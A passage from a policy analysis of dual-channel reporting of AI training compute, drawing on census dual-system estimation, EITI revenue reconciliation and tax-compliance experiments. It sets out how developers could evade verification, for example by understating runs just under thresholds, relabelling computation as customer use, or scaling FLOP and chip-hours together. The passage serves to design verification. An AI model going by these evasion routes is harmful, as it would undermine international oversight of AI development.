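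| Share of honest pairs flagged | Ratio tolerated | False alarms in 200 honest pairs | Chance of flagging a run understated by a third | Chance of flagging a run understated by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.42 | 20 | 61% | 95% |
| 5% | 1.52 | 10 | 48% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.73 | 2 | 25% | 76% |

If the body flagged only pairs in which the state's figure is higher, it could lower the tolerated ratio from 1.52 to 1.42 with the same 10 false alarms. But it would then miss governments that understate runs.

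These figures are probably optimistic. If both errors were 0.15, half of all honest pairs would agree to within about 15%, but the two methods Erben and colleagues compared typically differed by a factor of 1.4. A government that has to guess how much of the chips' capacity was used might have an error of 0.3. The 5% rule would then allow a ratio of 1.9, and a developer could hide nearly half of a run's computation with a fair chance of escaping notice. Comparing chips and days first would reduce the problem, but small violations would still be hard to separate from noise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes this limitation for verification methods that use sampling and approximation.

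A developer that understates every run is easier to catch. Averaging the log ratios of four runs halves the spread, and a 5% rule applied to the average catches a consistent understatement of one third about 97% of the time. However, averaging only reduces errors that vary from run to run. If officials always assume 40% utilisation and an efficient company always achieves 50%, the body will see a persistent gap even if both filings are honest. Such a gap looks like understatement only when the company is less efficient than officials assume, so a company with old or badly connected chips could repeatedly come under suspicion.

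#### When the filings agree too well

Shared errors make the filings agree more closely without making either more accurate. Suppose both parties take their utilisation figure from the same industry report and their errors now have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the log ratio falls from 0.21 to about 0.09, and 95% of pairs agree to within a factor of 1.2. A body that saw only the ratios might mistake this for better counting by both parties. If the industry report were wrong by a third, both figures would be wrong by a third, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

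Very close agreement can therefore be a warning sign. With independent errors of 0.15, only about 15 of 200 pairs of filings would agree to within 2%. If 150 did, the body should suspect that the state was copying the developer's figures and labelling them as its own.

How much a match shows also depends on where the state got its figure. Suppose one filing in ten understates its run by half. If the state got its figure independently, 95% of the honest filings and about 10% of the false ones pass under the 5% rule, so a match lowers the chance that a filing is false from 10% to about 1%. If the state copied the developer's figure, every filing passes and the chance stays at 10%.

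### Estimating the runs that neither party reports

The body can sometimes use dual-system estimation to estimate how many runs are missing from both filings. This method uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases appear on neither.

Suppose the developers in one country list 40 runs, the state lists 36, and 30 appear on both lists.

| | State lists the run | State doesn't list it | Total |
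|---|---|---|---|
| Developers list the run | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Developers don't list it | 6 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 36 | unknown | unknown |

The state found 30 of the developers' 40 runs, or 75%. If it finds runs equally well whether or not the developers report them, its 36 runs are 75% of the true total, which must be 48. The general formula is:

estimated total = developers' list × state's list / matches = 40 × 36 / 30 = 48

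The two lists contain 46 different runs (30 + 10 + 6), so the estimate implies that two runs are on neither list. It doesn't identify those runs or their developers. The estimate is also imprecise because there are so few cases. Its standard error is about 1.8 runs, so the number missing could be anywhere from zero to about five.

Missed matches inflate the estimate. If the body fails to recognise three of the 30 matches, perhaps because the state put the wrong company's name on them, the estimate rises from 48 to 53, and the body would look for runs that don't exist. False entries on either list also inflate the estimate, so before applying the formula, the body would have to remove sites where officials had mistaken customer use for training.

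#### How census-takers use the method

The US census has used dual-system estimation to measure its coverage since 1980, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Post-Enumeration Surveys*. After the census, the Bureau surveys people in a sample of areas and matches them one by one to the census records. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, explains that the Bureau tries to keep the two counts independent by separating the two operations and having survey staff compile their own address list instead of using the census list. If they used the same list, both counts would miss any household absent from it. The same reasoning supports having officials find large AI computing sites themselves instead of starting from the developers' list.

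The 2020 results also show why the body should match individual runs instead of comparing totals. The survey estimated that the census had omitted 5.8% of people living in households. Yet the census total was 0.24% below the survey's estimate, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Duplicates, other wrong entries and people whose records the Bureau had filled in statistically offset almost all of these omissions. A developer's yearly total could likewise match the state's if one of the two filings omitted a run but overestimated another run by a similar amount.

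#### Why it fails when both parties miss the same runs

Dual-system estimation, like the comparison itself, depends on the two filings being independent, so it cannot correct for false filings that the developers and the state coordinate. Suppose that, besides the 48 runs in the example, there are 12 more that both have agreed to hide. The true total is 60, but the lists still contain 40 and 36 runs with 30 matches, so the estimate is still 48.

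Copying also distorts the estimate. If the state adds all of the developers' runs to its own list, the list grows to 46 and the matches to 40. The estimate becomes 40 × 46 / 40 = 46, which implies that no runs are missing. The body would have had a more accurate estimate if the state had not copied the developers' runs.

The estimate can be too low even when nobody copies or conspires. Suppose there are 50 runs at large sites, where each party finds 80%, and 50 at small sites, where each finds 20%. At the large sites, each party lists 40 runs and 32 match. At the small sites, each lists 10 and two match. Each party therefore lists 50 runs in total, 34 of which match, and the formula gives about 74 runs instead of 100. This happens because the same runs are hard for both parties to find, so the state finds a larger share of the runs the developers listed than of the runs they missed.

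Statisticians call this correlation bias, and one remedy is to estimate each group separately. In this example, 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 for the large sites and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50 for the small ones, which add up to the true total. The Census Bureau similarly groups people by characteristics such as race and whether they own or rent their home. Grouping only helps if the statistician knows which characteristics make a case hard to find. With only two matches among the small sites, a single mistaken pairing would also change their estimate greatly.

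This problem has occurred in the census. Shores (2002), in *A.C.E. Revision II*, found strong signs that the 2000 census and its survey had both missed many of the same adult Black men. The evidence came from demographic analysis, a third source that estimates the population mainly from records of births, deaths and migration. Among Black people aged 30 to 49, dual-system estimation gave 81 men for every 100 women, whereas demographic analysis gave 89. Shores accepted the dual-system estimates for women and raised those for men until the ratios agreed. This raised the estimates for Black men by between 5.5% and 10.2%, depending on their age, and added about 805,000 people in total.

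More recent figures suggest that shared omissions persist. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census* reports that the census undercounted children under five by 2.79% according to the survey and 5.4% according to demographic analysis. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the survey covers only households and demographic analysis has its own errors. But the census and the survey both rely on adults to list the people in their home, so they could well leave out the same small children.

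For AI, the nearest equivalent of demographic analysis would be a count of chips from manufacturers' sales. If that count implied far more computing capacity than the two filings could account for, the body would have reason to distrust its estimate of two missing runs. This correction would be much rougher than Shores's, because the ratio of men to women in a population is fairly stable and well documented, while nobody knows what share of a country's AI chips to expect to be training large models in a given year.

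### The comparison among other checks

The two filings are only one way to find undeclared computing. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting unauthorised training or data centres and conclude that none is foolproof. They recommend combining them so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses. Five of the methods need no access to the country under suspicion:

| Check | What it can reveal | A way round it, from Wasil and colleagues | Would the state's filing already use it? |
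|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground, or pump heat into a lake | Perhaps, but other states can take their own |
| Electricity monitoring | Large, steady power use | Put the data centre inside a power plant | Very likely |
| Customs records | Large imports of chips | Make chips at home, or use older ones | Very likely |
| Financial records | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies | Quite possibly |
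| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites or runs | Keep the team small and secretive | Only if they go to their own government |

The last column is an inference, but it affects how much assurance the checks provide together. If a government used customs records to prepare its filing and the body then examines the same records, this amounts to only one check, and smuggled chips would be missing from both the filing and the records. Satellite images taken by another country, or a whistleblower who contacts the body directly, would add more assurance.

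*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, ranging from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. It describes the layers as largely independent, and in principle each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Comparing two filings could never do so, because the body would be checking one declaration against another without observing any chips. But the comparison could start sooner, because the chip-based layers still need years of research.

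Comparing the filings more effectively may also just lead violators to cheat in other ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the weakest check largely determines how well the whole system works. If the body became excellent at spotting understated runs at known sites, a developer could move its computation to an undeclared site. It might also understate a declared run by an amount too small to trigger the flagging rule and do more of the computation on hidden chips.

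How far developers would go to hide a training run depends on the consequences of declaring it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that large runs will take place in a few large data centres if no rule restricts them. Under a ban, violators would probably spread their work over many smaller sites. A reporting requirement should therefore be easier to check than a ban, because most developers would have little reason to leave the large sites where officials can see them.

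#### Secret government runs

The comparison is weakest when a government trains a model itself. If a military laboratory carries out the run, the developer is part of the state, and the same officials can decide what both filings contain. A secret run may therefore appear on neither list, and dual-system estimation won't count it. The 2020 census had a similar problem, though without any intent to conceal. Its follow-up survey excluded student housing by design, so it couldn't detect the serious errors that the National Academies found in the count of students living there.

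Whistleblowers may not help much either. Harack and colleagues think whistleblower schemes can work in fairly open settings, such as academic research, but assume they won't work for militaries or secret government projects. A state can give the work to loyal staff, keep everyone else from learning about it, and threaten people who might talk. Other countries would then have to rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, through satellites, intelligence work and records of chip sales. Sales records might reveal undeclared chips, but they couldn't show whether a secret laboratory was using them to train a model.

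One partial answer would be to let governments openly declare some sites off limits. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin by letting each state exempt a limited number of sites or computing jobs from some scrutiny. The number and size of the exemptions would give other states a rough idea of how much computing went to purposes such as military AI. In a dual-channel scheme, the government could report how many chips are at its exempt sites without saying how they are used. The body would then subtract those chips from the national total before looking for missing ones. A government could still understate the exempt number, but it would also have to keep the extra chips out of other countries' sales records.

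## What has happened where companies and governments already report the same activity?

The closest existing parallel to dual-channel reporting is in oil, gas and mining, where companies pay governments large sums in taxes, royalties and fees. In the early 2000s, the public in many producing countries had very little data on these payments. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international standard that governments choose to adopt, aimed to make more of this data public. Companies report what they paid, the government reports what it received, and an accountant called the independent administrator compares the two. By February 2020 the scheme had covered $2.6 trillion of revenue in more than 50 countries, according to the foreword to *Bridging the gap* (2020), by Anwar Ravat.

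The EITI differs from a dual-channel scheme in who compares the figures. Each country has a committee of officials, companies and civil-society groups, which has usually hired the administrator and published the results. The EITI's international board writes the rules and grades how well countries follow them, but it doesn't compare the figures itself. The EITI's experience applies to AI only by analogy.

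### One reporting cycle

UK EITI's *Approach and Methodology for Payments Report for 2024*, for example, describes how the British committee first decided which payments to compare. The committee chose several taxes on oil and gas profits, corporation tax from mining and quarrying companies, and payments to the Crown Estate and Crown Estate Scotland, which manage public land and seabed. The comparison included a type of payment if a corporate group's net payments of that type reached £86,000 over the year.

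British law keeps tax records confidential, so companies take part voluntarily and sign a waiver. The organisers started their list with the 48 companies that had taken part the year before, then added others, including four that the tax authority, HMRC, had identified as above the threshold. They sent forms to 74 companies. Twenty declined, six turned out to be below the threshold, one had been bought by another company on the list, and the remaining 47 took part.

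A senior official at each company approved its form, and HMRC and the two Crown bodies separately reported what they had received. The committee asked for no extra audit because it considered the existing rules on company and government accounts robust enough. The administrator compared the two sets of figures and contacted both sides about any difference above 1% or £10,000, whichever was lower. This threshold was strict for large payments. BP paid £411 million under one levy, so a difference of just over £10,000, about one part in 41,000, would have prompted a query.

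In the results UK EITI (2025) published in November, the government and the participating companies each reported about £5.23 billion, and the final difference was £31. At the end of an earlier cycle, UK EITI could not explain £4,982, or 0.002% of the total. The £31 doesn't show how far apart the first returns were, because it is what remained after the administrator had followed up on the differences. It is also a difference between totals, so one company's excess could offset another's shortfall, although any remaining differences were individually too small to pursue.

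Some of the agreement comes from a counting rule. A large oil company may pay two oil taxes in the same instalment as ordinary corporation tax, which the committee wants to exclude, and work out the split only later. The company reports only the oil taxes if it labelled them when it paid, and otherwise reports the whole instalment. The company and HMRC can therefore agree to the pound on a figure that includes tax the committee wanted to leave out. A rule for counting FLOP could likewise produce close agreement between developers and states on a figure that doesn't quite measure what people wanted to know.

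The government's figures also showed that companies that declined to report had paid £74.7 million, or 1.4% of the total. The comparison still covered 97.1% of payments by value. A second filer with its own records is useful because it can report a company's payments even if the company does not.

The committee leaves some payments unmatched. Since 2022, only the oil and gas regulator has reported licence fees and an industry levy, because earlier rounds found no material discrepancies in them. Only companies report what they pay local councils under planning agreements, because the state has no central record of those payments. In 2024, only one company, ENI, made a planning payment large enough to report (£94,627).

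### A rougher start in the Philippines

The first Philippine report covered payments in 2012 and took 18 months to produce. A preliminary comparison found that the government had recorded 2.87 billion pesos (about $64 million) less than companies reported paying. The final report, published two months later, left 58.2 million pesos unexplained, according to Rappler's *Discrepancy in revenue from extraction firms less than 1%*. The gap had fallen from about 5% to about 0.1% of the 52.7 billion pesos that the two sides reconciled.

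The follow-up therefore removed 98% of the original discrepancy. Anyone who had treated the first comparison as proof of missing money would have raised a mostly false alarm. An international body comparing AI filings should expect something similar in its first few years, while people are still learning the forms and before anyone has found the ambiguous definitions.

Of the amount that remained, 52 million pesos related to the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples, whose figure was off by 153%. The commission was decentralised, and its reports came from many offices outside the capital. Here the comparison exposed a failed control in government record-keeping. Only one side could produce proof of the disputed payments, which isn't enough to show that someone stole the money or that a company lied.

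Participation was less complete than in Britain, with 36 of 52 invited companies taking part. The committee had wanted to include coal, but the company that mined most of the country's coal declined, and the tax authority could not legally disclose taxpayers' information without their consent. The 0.1% gap among participating companies is weak evidence about the companies that refused.

### What an independent review found

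Neither cycle uncovered a large hidden sum. In February 2018 the EITI's board ordered a review of whether the exercise still served its purpose. Ravat (2019), in *Independent Review of EITI Reports and Reconciliation Reports*, examined 30 country reports: all 25 issued in 2018 up to that point, and five from the two previous years. The EITI reissued the review in 2020 as *Bridging the gap*.

Ravat found that administrators spent much of their effort on small differences. In their reports, they mostly attributed these to clerical slips, misclassification or timing, and "very seldom" gave a substantive reason. A timing error occurs, for example, when a company pays on 30 December and the tax office books the money on 2 January, so the two report it in different years. The pattern held across most reports, and from year to year within a country.

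The review doesn't count discrepancies by cause, and it relies on the explanations that administrators had accepted. It leaves out Nigeria and Iraq, two major resource-rich members, because the format of their reports was so unusual, so "very seldom" may not apply to them. Still, the sample covered just over half of the countries in the scheme, and an accountant reading 30 reports would probably have noticed if large unexplained sums were common.

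The finding may mean that both sides usually report payments honestly, perhaps partly because they know somebody will compare their reports. It may also mean that the comparison can't detect the kinds of dishonesty that matter most. Suppose a mining company owes $100 million in royalties but uses false accounting to pay only $60 million. The company and the government would both report $60 million, so their reports would match. The draft terms of reference that EITI (2024) published in May describe conventional reconciliation as "agnostic" on whether companies paid what the law required. According to Ravat, finding out would take a detailed tax audit or a forensic investigation that redid the underlying calculations.

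The equivalent in AI would be a training run whose compute the developer and the state both report correctly, but which was unauthorized or produced a dangerous model. Two accurate FLOP totals wouldn't reveal either problem. The body would have to check separately, with other evidence, whether the run followed the rules that applied to it.

#### Why reconciliation is not an audit

Ravat found an "almost universal" belief among the people involved that administrators' work certified the data as reliable. The administrators explicitly denied this in almost every report. They work under an international standard for "agreed-upon procedures", so they carry out steps settled in advance, report the facts they find, and leave readers to draw their own conclusions. The British administrator gives the same disclaimer.

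Ravat nevertheless judged the overall procedures broadly adequate, with caveats, for keeping the data reliable. The two positions are compatible because most of the assurance comes from checks other than matching. Companies and agencies normally have audited accounts, and senior officials or auditors confirm that the EITI figures agree with them. Even so, countries often fall short. By 2018, 71% of the countries that the EITI had graded had made less than satisfactory progress on data assurance, and 57% on the completeness of their reporting.

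AI developers have audited financial accounts, but there is no comparable tradition of auditing how many FLOP a company used. AI reporting would therefore have to rely more on comparing company and government filings than the EITI does, with less auditing to support those filings. The misunderstanding could also easily recur. If an international body announced that a country's filings matched, many people would think it had verified the training runs. The body would be wise to publish a short description of what it compared alongside any result.

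#### Delay and cost

EITI reports came out on average about 18 months after the end of the year they covered, a delay that hadn't changed since 2014. Every report in Ravat's sample issued in 2018 covered 2015 or 2016. The current EITI standard allows a delay of up to two years, so countries can publish data on 2023 as late as 31 December 2025.

Britain's reporting got faster with practice, but only up to a point. The first report took 16 months. UK EITI (2020) noted that the delay was down to 11 months and promised to look for further ways to shorten it, but five years later it was still about 11 months. This suggests, though one country can't prove it, that the delay in an annual cycle with written follow-up can't be cut much below a year. A body working at this pace would often finish comparing the filings on a training run well after the model was in use. Quarterly filing would allow an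 earlier first comparison, but explaining the differences could still be slow.

The administrator cost an average of $100,000 to $125,000 per report, or $4 million to $5 million a year across all countries. The median total cost of running the EITI in a country was about $370,000. These figures don't include the full burden on companies and agencies, which Ravat couldn't estimate because reports generally don't disclose it. The level of detail added to the work. An administrator might check 20 to 30 kinds of payment for each of 50 to 100 companies, and many reports were 300 pages or longer.

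Ravat also found few firms bidding for the work. Firms based outside Africa prepared two-thirds of the 15 African reports he reviewed, and one foreign firm prepared more than half. Reports by local firms explained the industry better. Even fewer people may be able to reconcile two accounts of a training run, and many of them presumably work for the developers.

### Why the EITI loosened the matching rule

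Ravat proposed letting countries with a good record stop reconciling company and government figures. The national EITI office would compile the government's figures, the state auditor could sign them off, and the committee could order spot checks where something looked odd. New members and countries with weak institutions would generally keep reconciling. In a few countries with especially weak systems, reconciliation seemed to be filling gaps in the government's data, since no single agency had complete or reliable figures.

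His argument was partly about money and attention. He said committees were spending their time on clerical errors when they could have been asking how the country awarded its mining licences or who owned the companies. He also said compiling one set of figures would be faster.

A further argument concerned electronic tax systems. When a company files and pays online, its record of the payment and the government's record of the receipt are often the same entry, so asking both sides for the number retrieves that entry twice. This produces a copied filing without any intent to deceive. The same could happen in AI if a government built an online portal for developers and then sent the portal's contents to the international body as its own filing. Dropping the match loses little in the EITI, because the tax authority can see the money arrive, but an AI portal would hold only what developers had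 typed into it.

A check that rarely finds anything may still be useful, since the comparison itself may be why companies and agencies keep tidy records. A review of finished reports can't separate that effect from ordinary honesty. Dropping the check is riskier with an adversarial developer, which could file accurately for several years, wait for the body to relax, and then conceal a run. In slides prepared in June, EITI (2024) also stresses the value of an independent third party where people have little trust in the government or in companies.

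At that point the board had approved only conventional reconciliation as a standard procedure. The new terms of reference offered four, based on what countries had tried, including during the Covid-19 pandemic:

| Procedure | What gets compared | Countries using it, according to EITI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation with management sign-off | Company payments and government receipts, with managers confirming that the figures agree with audited accounts | Most |
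| Reconciliation with auditors' opinions | The same, with auditors certifying each side's form | Seven, including Mongolia and Senegal |
| Reconciliation between agencies | One agency's figures and another's, such as customs and the treasury | Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo |
| Risk-based checks | Actual revenue and the range that would be expected, with closer checks where the risk is high | Germany and Mauritania |

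By December 2024 the EITI board had confirmed the risk-based approach as a standard procedure, according to the EITI's German branch, which had piloted it since 2020 (D-EITI 2024). The EITI therefore no longer requires every country to match company figures against government figures. The 2023 standard calls for disclosure of company payments "and/or" government revenues. Companies that make material payments must still report them unless the national committee has agreed that one side may report alone. The committee must also choose one of the board's standard procedures for checking the data and explain its choice, or get the board's approval in advance for a different procedure.

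The two newer methods may be more useful for AI than the traditional one. Comparing agencies' records would suit a government whose knowledge of computing is scattered among customs, the grid operator and local planners. If the records disagreed, officials could find the gaps in the state's filing before sending it abroad.

Users of the risk-based method first identify where false figures are most likely, based on each organisation's controls, past audit findings and corruption cases. They then estimate a range for what revenue should have been, using information such as production volumes and company income, and compare it with the actual figure. A government could make the same kind of estimate for a data centre from its chips and electricity use. It would then look closely only at sites whose declared training fell well outside the range, or whose owners had poor controls. The developer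 would still file its report, and the state would have its own estimate to compare with that report.

### How far does a training run resemble a payment?

When a company pays a government, both record the payment for their own purposes, so two records exist without any special effort. Other paired reports also come from an exchange between two parties, such as when an exporting and an importing country each declare a shipment of chemicals, or an employer and a worker each report the same wages to the tax office. Training a model involves no such exchange with the state, so when a developer runs its own chips in its own building, officials must create a record themselves.

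Britain's planning payments are therefore a better guide to AI than its oil taxes. The payments involve public money, the government is competent, and the reporting scheme has run for more than ten years. Yet the committee accepted only the company's account because there was no central record to match it against. A government that agreed to dual-channel reporting before building a way to observe training runs would probably end up in the same position, either leaving fields blank or copying the developer's answers.

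Payments can also be measured more exactly than computation, so an honest company and an honest treasury can report the same number of pounds. If FLOP estimates have the errors assumed earlier, typically 15% on each side, about 192 of 200 honest pairs would fail Britain's 1% test. AI reporting should not aim for the EITI's tiny residual gaps, and a body that demanded them would encourage governments to copy developers' figures.

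Differences in EITI reports are easier to settle because administrators can ask for payment vouchers and check them against the other side's books. If a developer's figure for a training run differs from the state's, the most detailed evidence will usually be the developer's own job logs. The state, with only a range based on power use, may have no good reason to reject them, so repeated follow-up could gradually move the state's figures towards the developer's. A low final discrepancy would then reflect which side had more detailed records. The body could guard against this by keeping the original filings and publishing the gap both before and after follow-up.

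Missing participants would also matter more in a scheme for AI training runs. Twenty British companies could decline to take part with little effect because they paid only 1.4% of the money. Large training runs are concentrated in a handful of companies, so one refusal could remove much of the activity the scheme was meant to cover, as happened with coal in the Philippines. A state with its own evidence could still report that company's sites, but a purely voluntary scheme would be very vulnerable to such a refusal.

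The analogy is much stronger for the chips, rented computing and electricity that a developer buys, because each seller normally keeps its own record of the sale. A government could require sellers to report these sales and compare their reports with the developer's declared chips, chip-hours and energy use. This would be similar to what EITI administrators do, with the seller in place of the treasury. Officials would then have to judge only how much of the purchased computing went into training. The electricity comparison wouldn't work for a developer that generated its own power, because it would be both buyer and seller.

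## Why would a developer underreport, and does a second report deter it?

A developer's figure for a training run can be too low without any dishonesty. An engineer might count a dataset once when the model went through it many times. The company's lawyers might read a disputed rule in the company's favor, for example by leaving out text that a model generated and the engineers threw away. The figure might also be right but arrive months late, and until then the run appears only in the state's filing. Deliberate understatement means the company knows its figure is too low, or knows it has left out a run, and files anyway.

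The international body needs to separate these cases because they call for different responses. A mistake in arithmetic needs a correction, and a disputed definition needs a clearer rule. Heavy fines for honest mistakes would lead developers to report as little detail as possible. But the discrepancy can look the same in every case. A company deserves a closer look if its mistakes always make its runs look smaller, or if its runs keep landing just below a threshold. For a company that trains two or three very large models a year, such a pattern may take several years to appear.

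### What a developer could gain

Commercial secrecy is the most respectable motive for underreporting. A rival can use the size and dates of a run to estimate how much a company is spending and when to expect its next model. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the model's design, the computation, the data and the training techniques. The group, which included researchers at Google DeepMind, wanted much more reporting than existed then, but it would still have kept these details from other developers because they are commercially sensitive. Rivals and outside experts would receive only the reports on risks and safeguards. The first quality the group looked for in a government recipient was the capacity to protect highly sensitive information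 and stop others from misusing it.

A developer can have good reasons to disclose little, and some of them serve the public, since a leaked training method could help someone else build a dangerous model. But these reasons only justify withholding information openly. If a company leaves a field blank and explains why, the body knows what is missing and can argue about it, which it can't do if a false number hides the omission. The body can also weaken this motive for underreporting by asking for less, because a company has less reason to lie about chips and dates than about its training techniques.

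Another motive is to avoid duties that begin at a threshold. A developer whose run slightly exceeds the threshold may face safety evaluations, extra paperwork and a delayed release, while a competitor just below it faces none of these. The more burdensome the duties are, the more a developer gains by understating the run.

A developer has more reason to underreport if a report could lead to a pause or an inspection. If a regulator stopped a run on 50,000 chips for 90 days, and chip time cost an assumed $2 an hour, the idle chips alone would cost $216 million. The developer would also lose three months to its rivals. An inspection costs less, but inspectors might find other problems, and a developer that expects this could prefer not to draw attention to the run.

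Wanting to avoid a threshold and fearing a pause are motives inferred from the incentives. No developer is publicly known to have misstated a training run for either reason, though with so little checking, a case could easily have gone unnoticed.

Kolt and colleagues also suggest rewarding participation by letting only developers that contribute safety information receive it from others. This might persuade a hesitant company to join, but it would do less to make computation figures accurate, because a company could share useful safety findings and still understate how much computation its runs used.

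### When concealment pays

Economists usually treat this kind of decision as a gamble. For a developer that cares only about money, concealment pays if

gain from concealment > chance of detection × penalty

The penalty includes everything the developer loses if it is caught, such as fines, contracts and reputation. Detection means the body finds the false filing and can prove it.

Suppose concealing a run would gain a developer $50 million, and the penalty is $100 million. The body's inspectors would detect the concealment with a probability of 0.2, so the expected penalty is $20 million and concealment pays. Now add an independent state filing that would expose it with a probability of 0.5. The inspectors miss 80% of such cases and the state's filing misses half of those, so 40% escape both checks:

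chance of detection = 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6

The expected penalty rises to $60 million, and concealment no longer pays. A copied filing leaves the chance at 0.2.

| Checks in place | Chance of detection | Penalty above which a $50 million gain no longer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 0.2 | $250 million |
| Inspectors and a copied state filing | 0.2 | $250 million |
| Inspectors and a state filing that exposes a tenth of what they miss | 0.28 | about $179 million |
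| Inspectors and a state filing that exposes half of what they miss | 0.6 | about $83 million |

A strong second filing therefore lets a regulator deter the same offence with a third of the penalty. This is useful because courts and governments are often reluctant to impose very large fines, especially on a company they consider important to the economy.

The chance of detection also depends on how much the developer conceals. Suppose reporting starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stricter duties start at 10²⁶, and a run used 1.2 × 10²⁶. The developer can escape the stricter duties by reporting 9 × 10²⁵, which is 25% below the true figure. With typical estimation errors of 15% on each side and a rule that flags 5% of honest pairs of reports, the comparison would flag this filing only about 27% of the time. If flagged, the developer could blame an honest misjudgement of how heavily its chips were used,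 and the body would struggle to prove otherwise.

Leaving out a whole run at a known site is much riskier than slightly understating its size, because officials would notice a busy data centre whose owner had declared nothing. A second report should therefore deter complete omissions better than small understatements. Developers near a threshold need only a small understatement to stay below it, so comparing the two reports is least effective against those with the most obvious reason to cheat.

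The formula leaves out executives' worries about their own jobs and reputations, and the fact that a false filing may need the silence of every engineer who has seen the computing logs. But some managers will underestimate the chance of being caught. Deterrence depends on what the developer believes about the state's evidence when it files, so officials with good evidence may deter very little if developers don't know that they check.

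### What happened when tax authorities had a second report

Two tax studies give better evidence than the formula, though only by analogy. Employers report wages and banks report interest to the tax authority, which can compare these figures with the taxpayer's return.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment in Denmark with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

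The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported. They had no effect on income that a third party also reported, presumably because people were already declaring nearly all of it.

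The experiment randomised the audits and the letters but not which income had a second reporter, so part of the contrast could come from differences between groups such as employees and the self-employed. Still, the results fit the deterrence formula well. A Danish employee who understates a salary is almost certain to be caught, since the employer has already reported the exact amount. A state's rough estimate of a training run is much weaker evidence than an employer's exact report.

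Ecuador's experience was less encouraging. Its tax authority had begun to collect information on firms' sales from their business customers, who had to name the supplier to deduct a purchase from their own tax. Together with credit-card, customs and bank records, this gave the authority a minimum estimate of many firms' revenue, but for several years it hardly used the data. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had declared less revenue than this estimate, asking them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examined how the firms responded.

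In the three rounds of notices, only 19%, 11% and 16% of firms filed a corrected return. About 7% of the emails bounced and others probably went unread, but that can't explain such a low response. The authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it by hand, which was expensive, so it had little power over firms even after finding discrepancies. The same weakness could cancel the benefit of a second AI filing. If two checks expose 60% of false filings but only a third of the exposed developers pay a penalty, the chance that a false filing is penalized falls back to 0.2.

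Firms that raised their declared revenue added more when the notice stated the authority's own figure. In the two rounds that gave the figure, they added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and 36% of the firms that filed corrections matched the figure exactly. In the round that gave no figure, they added only 36 cents per dollar. The authority's figure was usually too low because it left out revenue such as cash sales to the public, so a firm that matched it exactly had probably still not declared everything.

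The firms then raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. Ecuador taxes profit, which is revenue minus costs, so the correction barely changed what they owed. For each dollar of discrepancy, taxable profit rose by

0.93 × (1 − 0.96) ≈ 0.037 dollars

or 3.7 cents. The most frequent increase was in "Other Administrative Costs", a line that the authority couldn't check without a full audit.

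Carrillo and colleagues compared each firm's return before and after the notice, without a formal control group. The lack of a control group matters less here because firms that received no notice almost never corrected old returns. It is less clear whether firms invented the extra costs. Some could have been real expenses that firms had previously left out to look smaller, since 26% of all returns declared costs below what suppliers and customs had reported. A firm that understates revenue and costs together can keep its profit margin looking normal, and the authority used the margin to choose whom to audit.

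Simple carelessness doesn't explain the evidence well. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and over half of the notices concerned more than $50,000. In the round of notices that stated no figure, firms added back only about a third of the gap, which a firm that had merely forgotten some sales would have had little reason to do.

Denmark and Ecuador differ in too many ways for a reliable comparison. The most likely interpretation is that second reports work well when they cover nearly everything that determines the tax and the authority can act on a mismatch. Ecuador's tax authority could match revenue far better than costs, and firms evaded tax by misreporting the costs it couldn't match.

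### Where a developer would move the missing computation

An AI filing can contain a category like "Other Administrative Costs". Suppose a site used 60 million chip-hours over a quarter, all on one training run, but the developer declares only 30 million. The government, which has counted the chips and read the electricity meter, reports 60 million. When the body asks about the gap, the developer corrects the site's total to 60 million and says the other 30 million went to answering customers' questions. The totals now match, but the declared run is still half its true size.

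A developer could also falsely claim that the missing half went to abandoned experiments, if the rules exclude those, or that the chips ran in a slower number format. It could also buy some of the computation from another company.

Developers could also copy the Ecuadorian firms' trick with profit margins. A company that wanted a run to look half its size could halve both the FLOP and the chip-hours it reported. The ratio between them would still imply that the chips ran at a normal share of their peak speed, so checking the filing for internal consistency would find nothing odd. The body would need outside evidence about the size of the site.

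Matching more fields would narrow these gaps. For instance, officials could compare a developer's sales with the computation it attributes to customers, and ask for logs when a deduction exceeds some share of the total. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that second reports depend on the authority's ability to audit what they don't cover. An AI body would probably find the same. It could start by auditing deductions at random, choosing the sites only after developers had filed.

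The body would learn more from a developer's correction if it asked the developer to recheck the run without revealing the state's figure. A developer told that the state reported 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP may just refile with that number.

### AI companies' record on disclosure

Evidence about how AI companies handle disclosure duties is recent and indirect. The two best-documented episodes concern summaries of training data in Europe and a security breach in Australia. Neither involved a filing about a training run or showed that a company gave a false figure.

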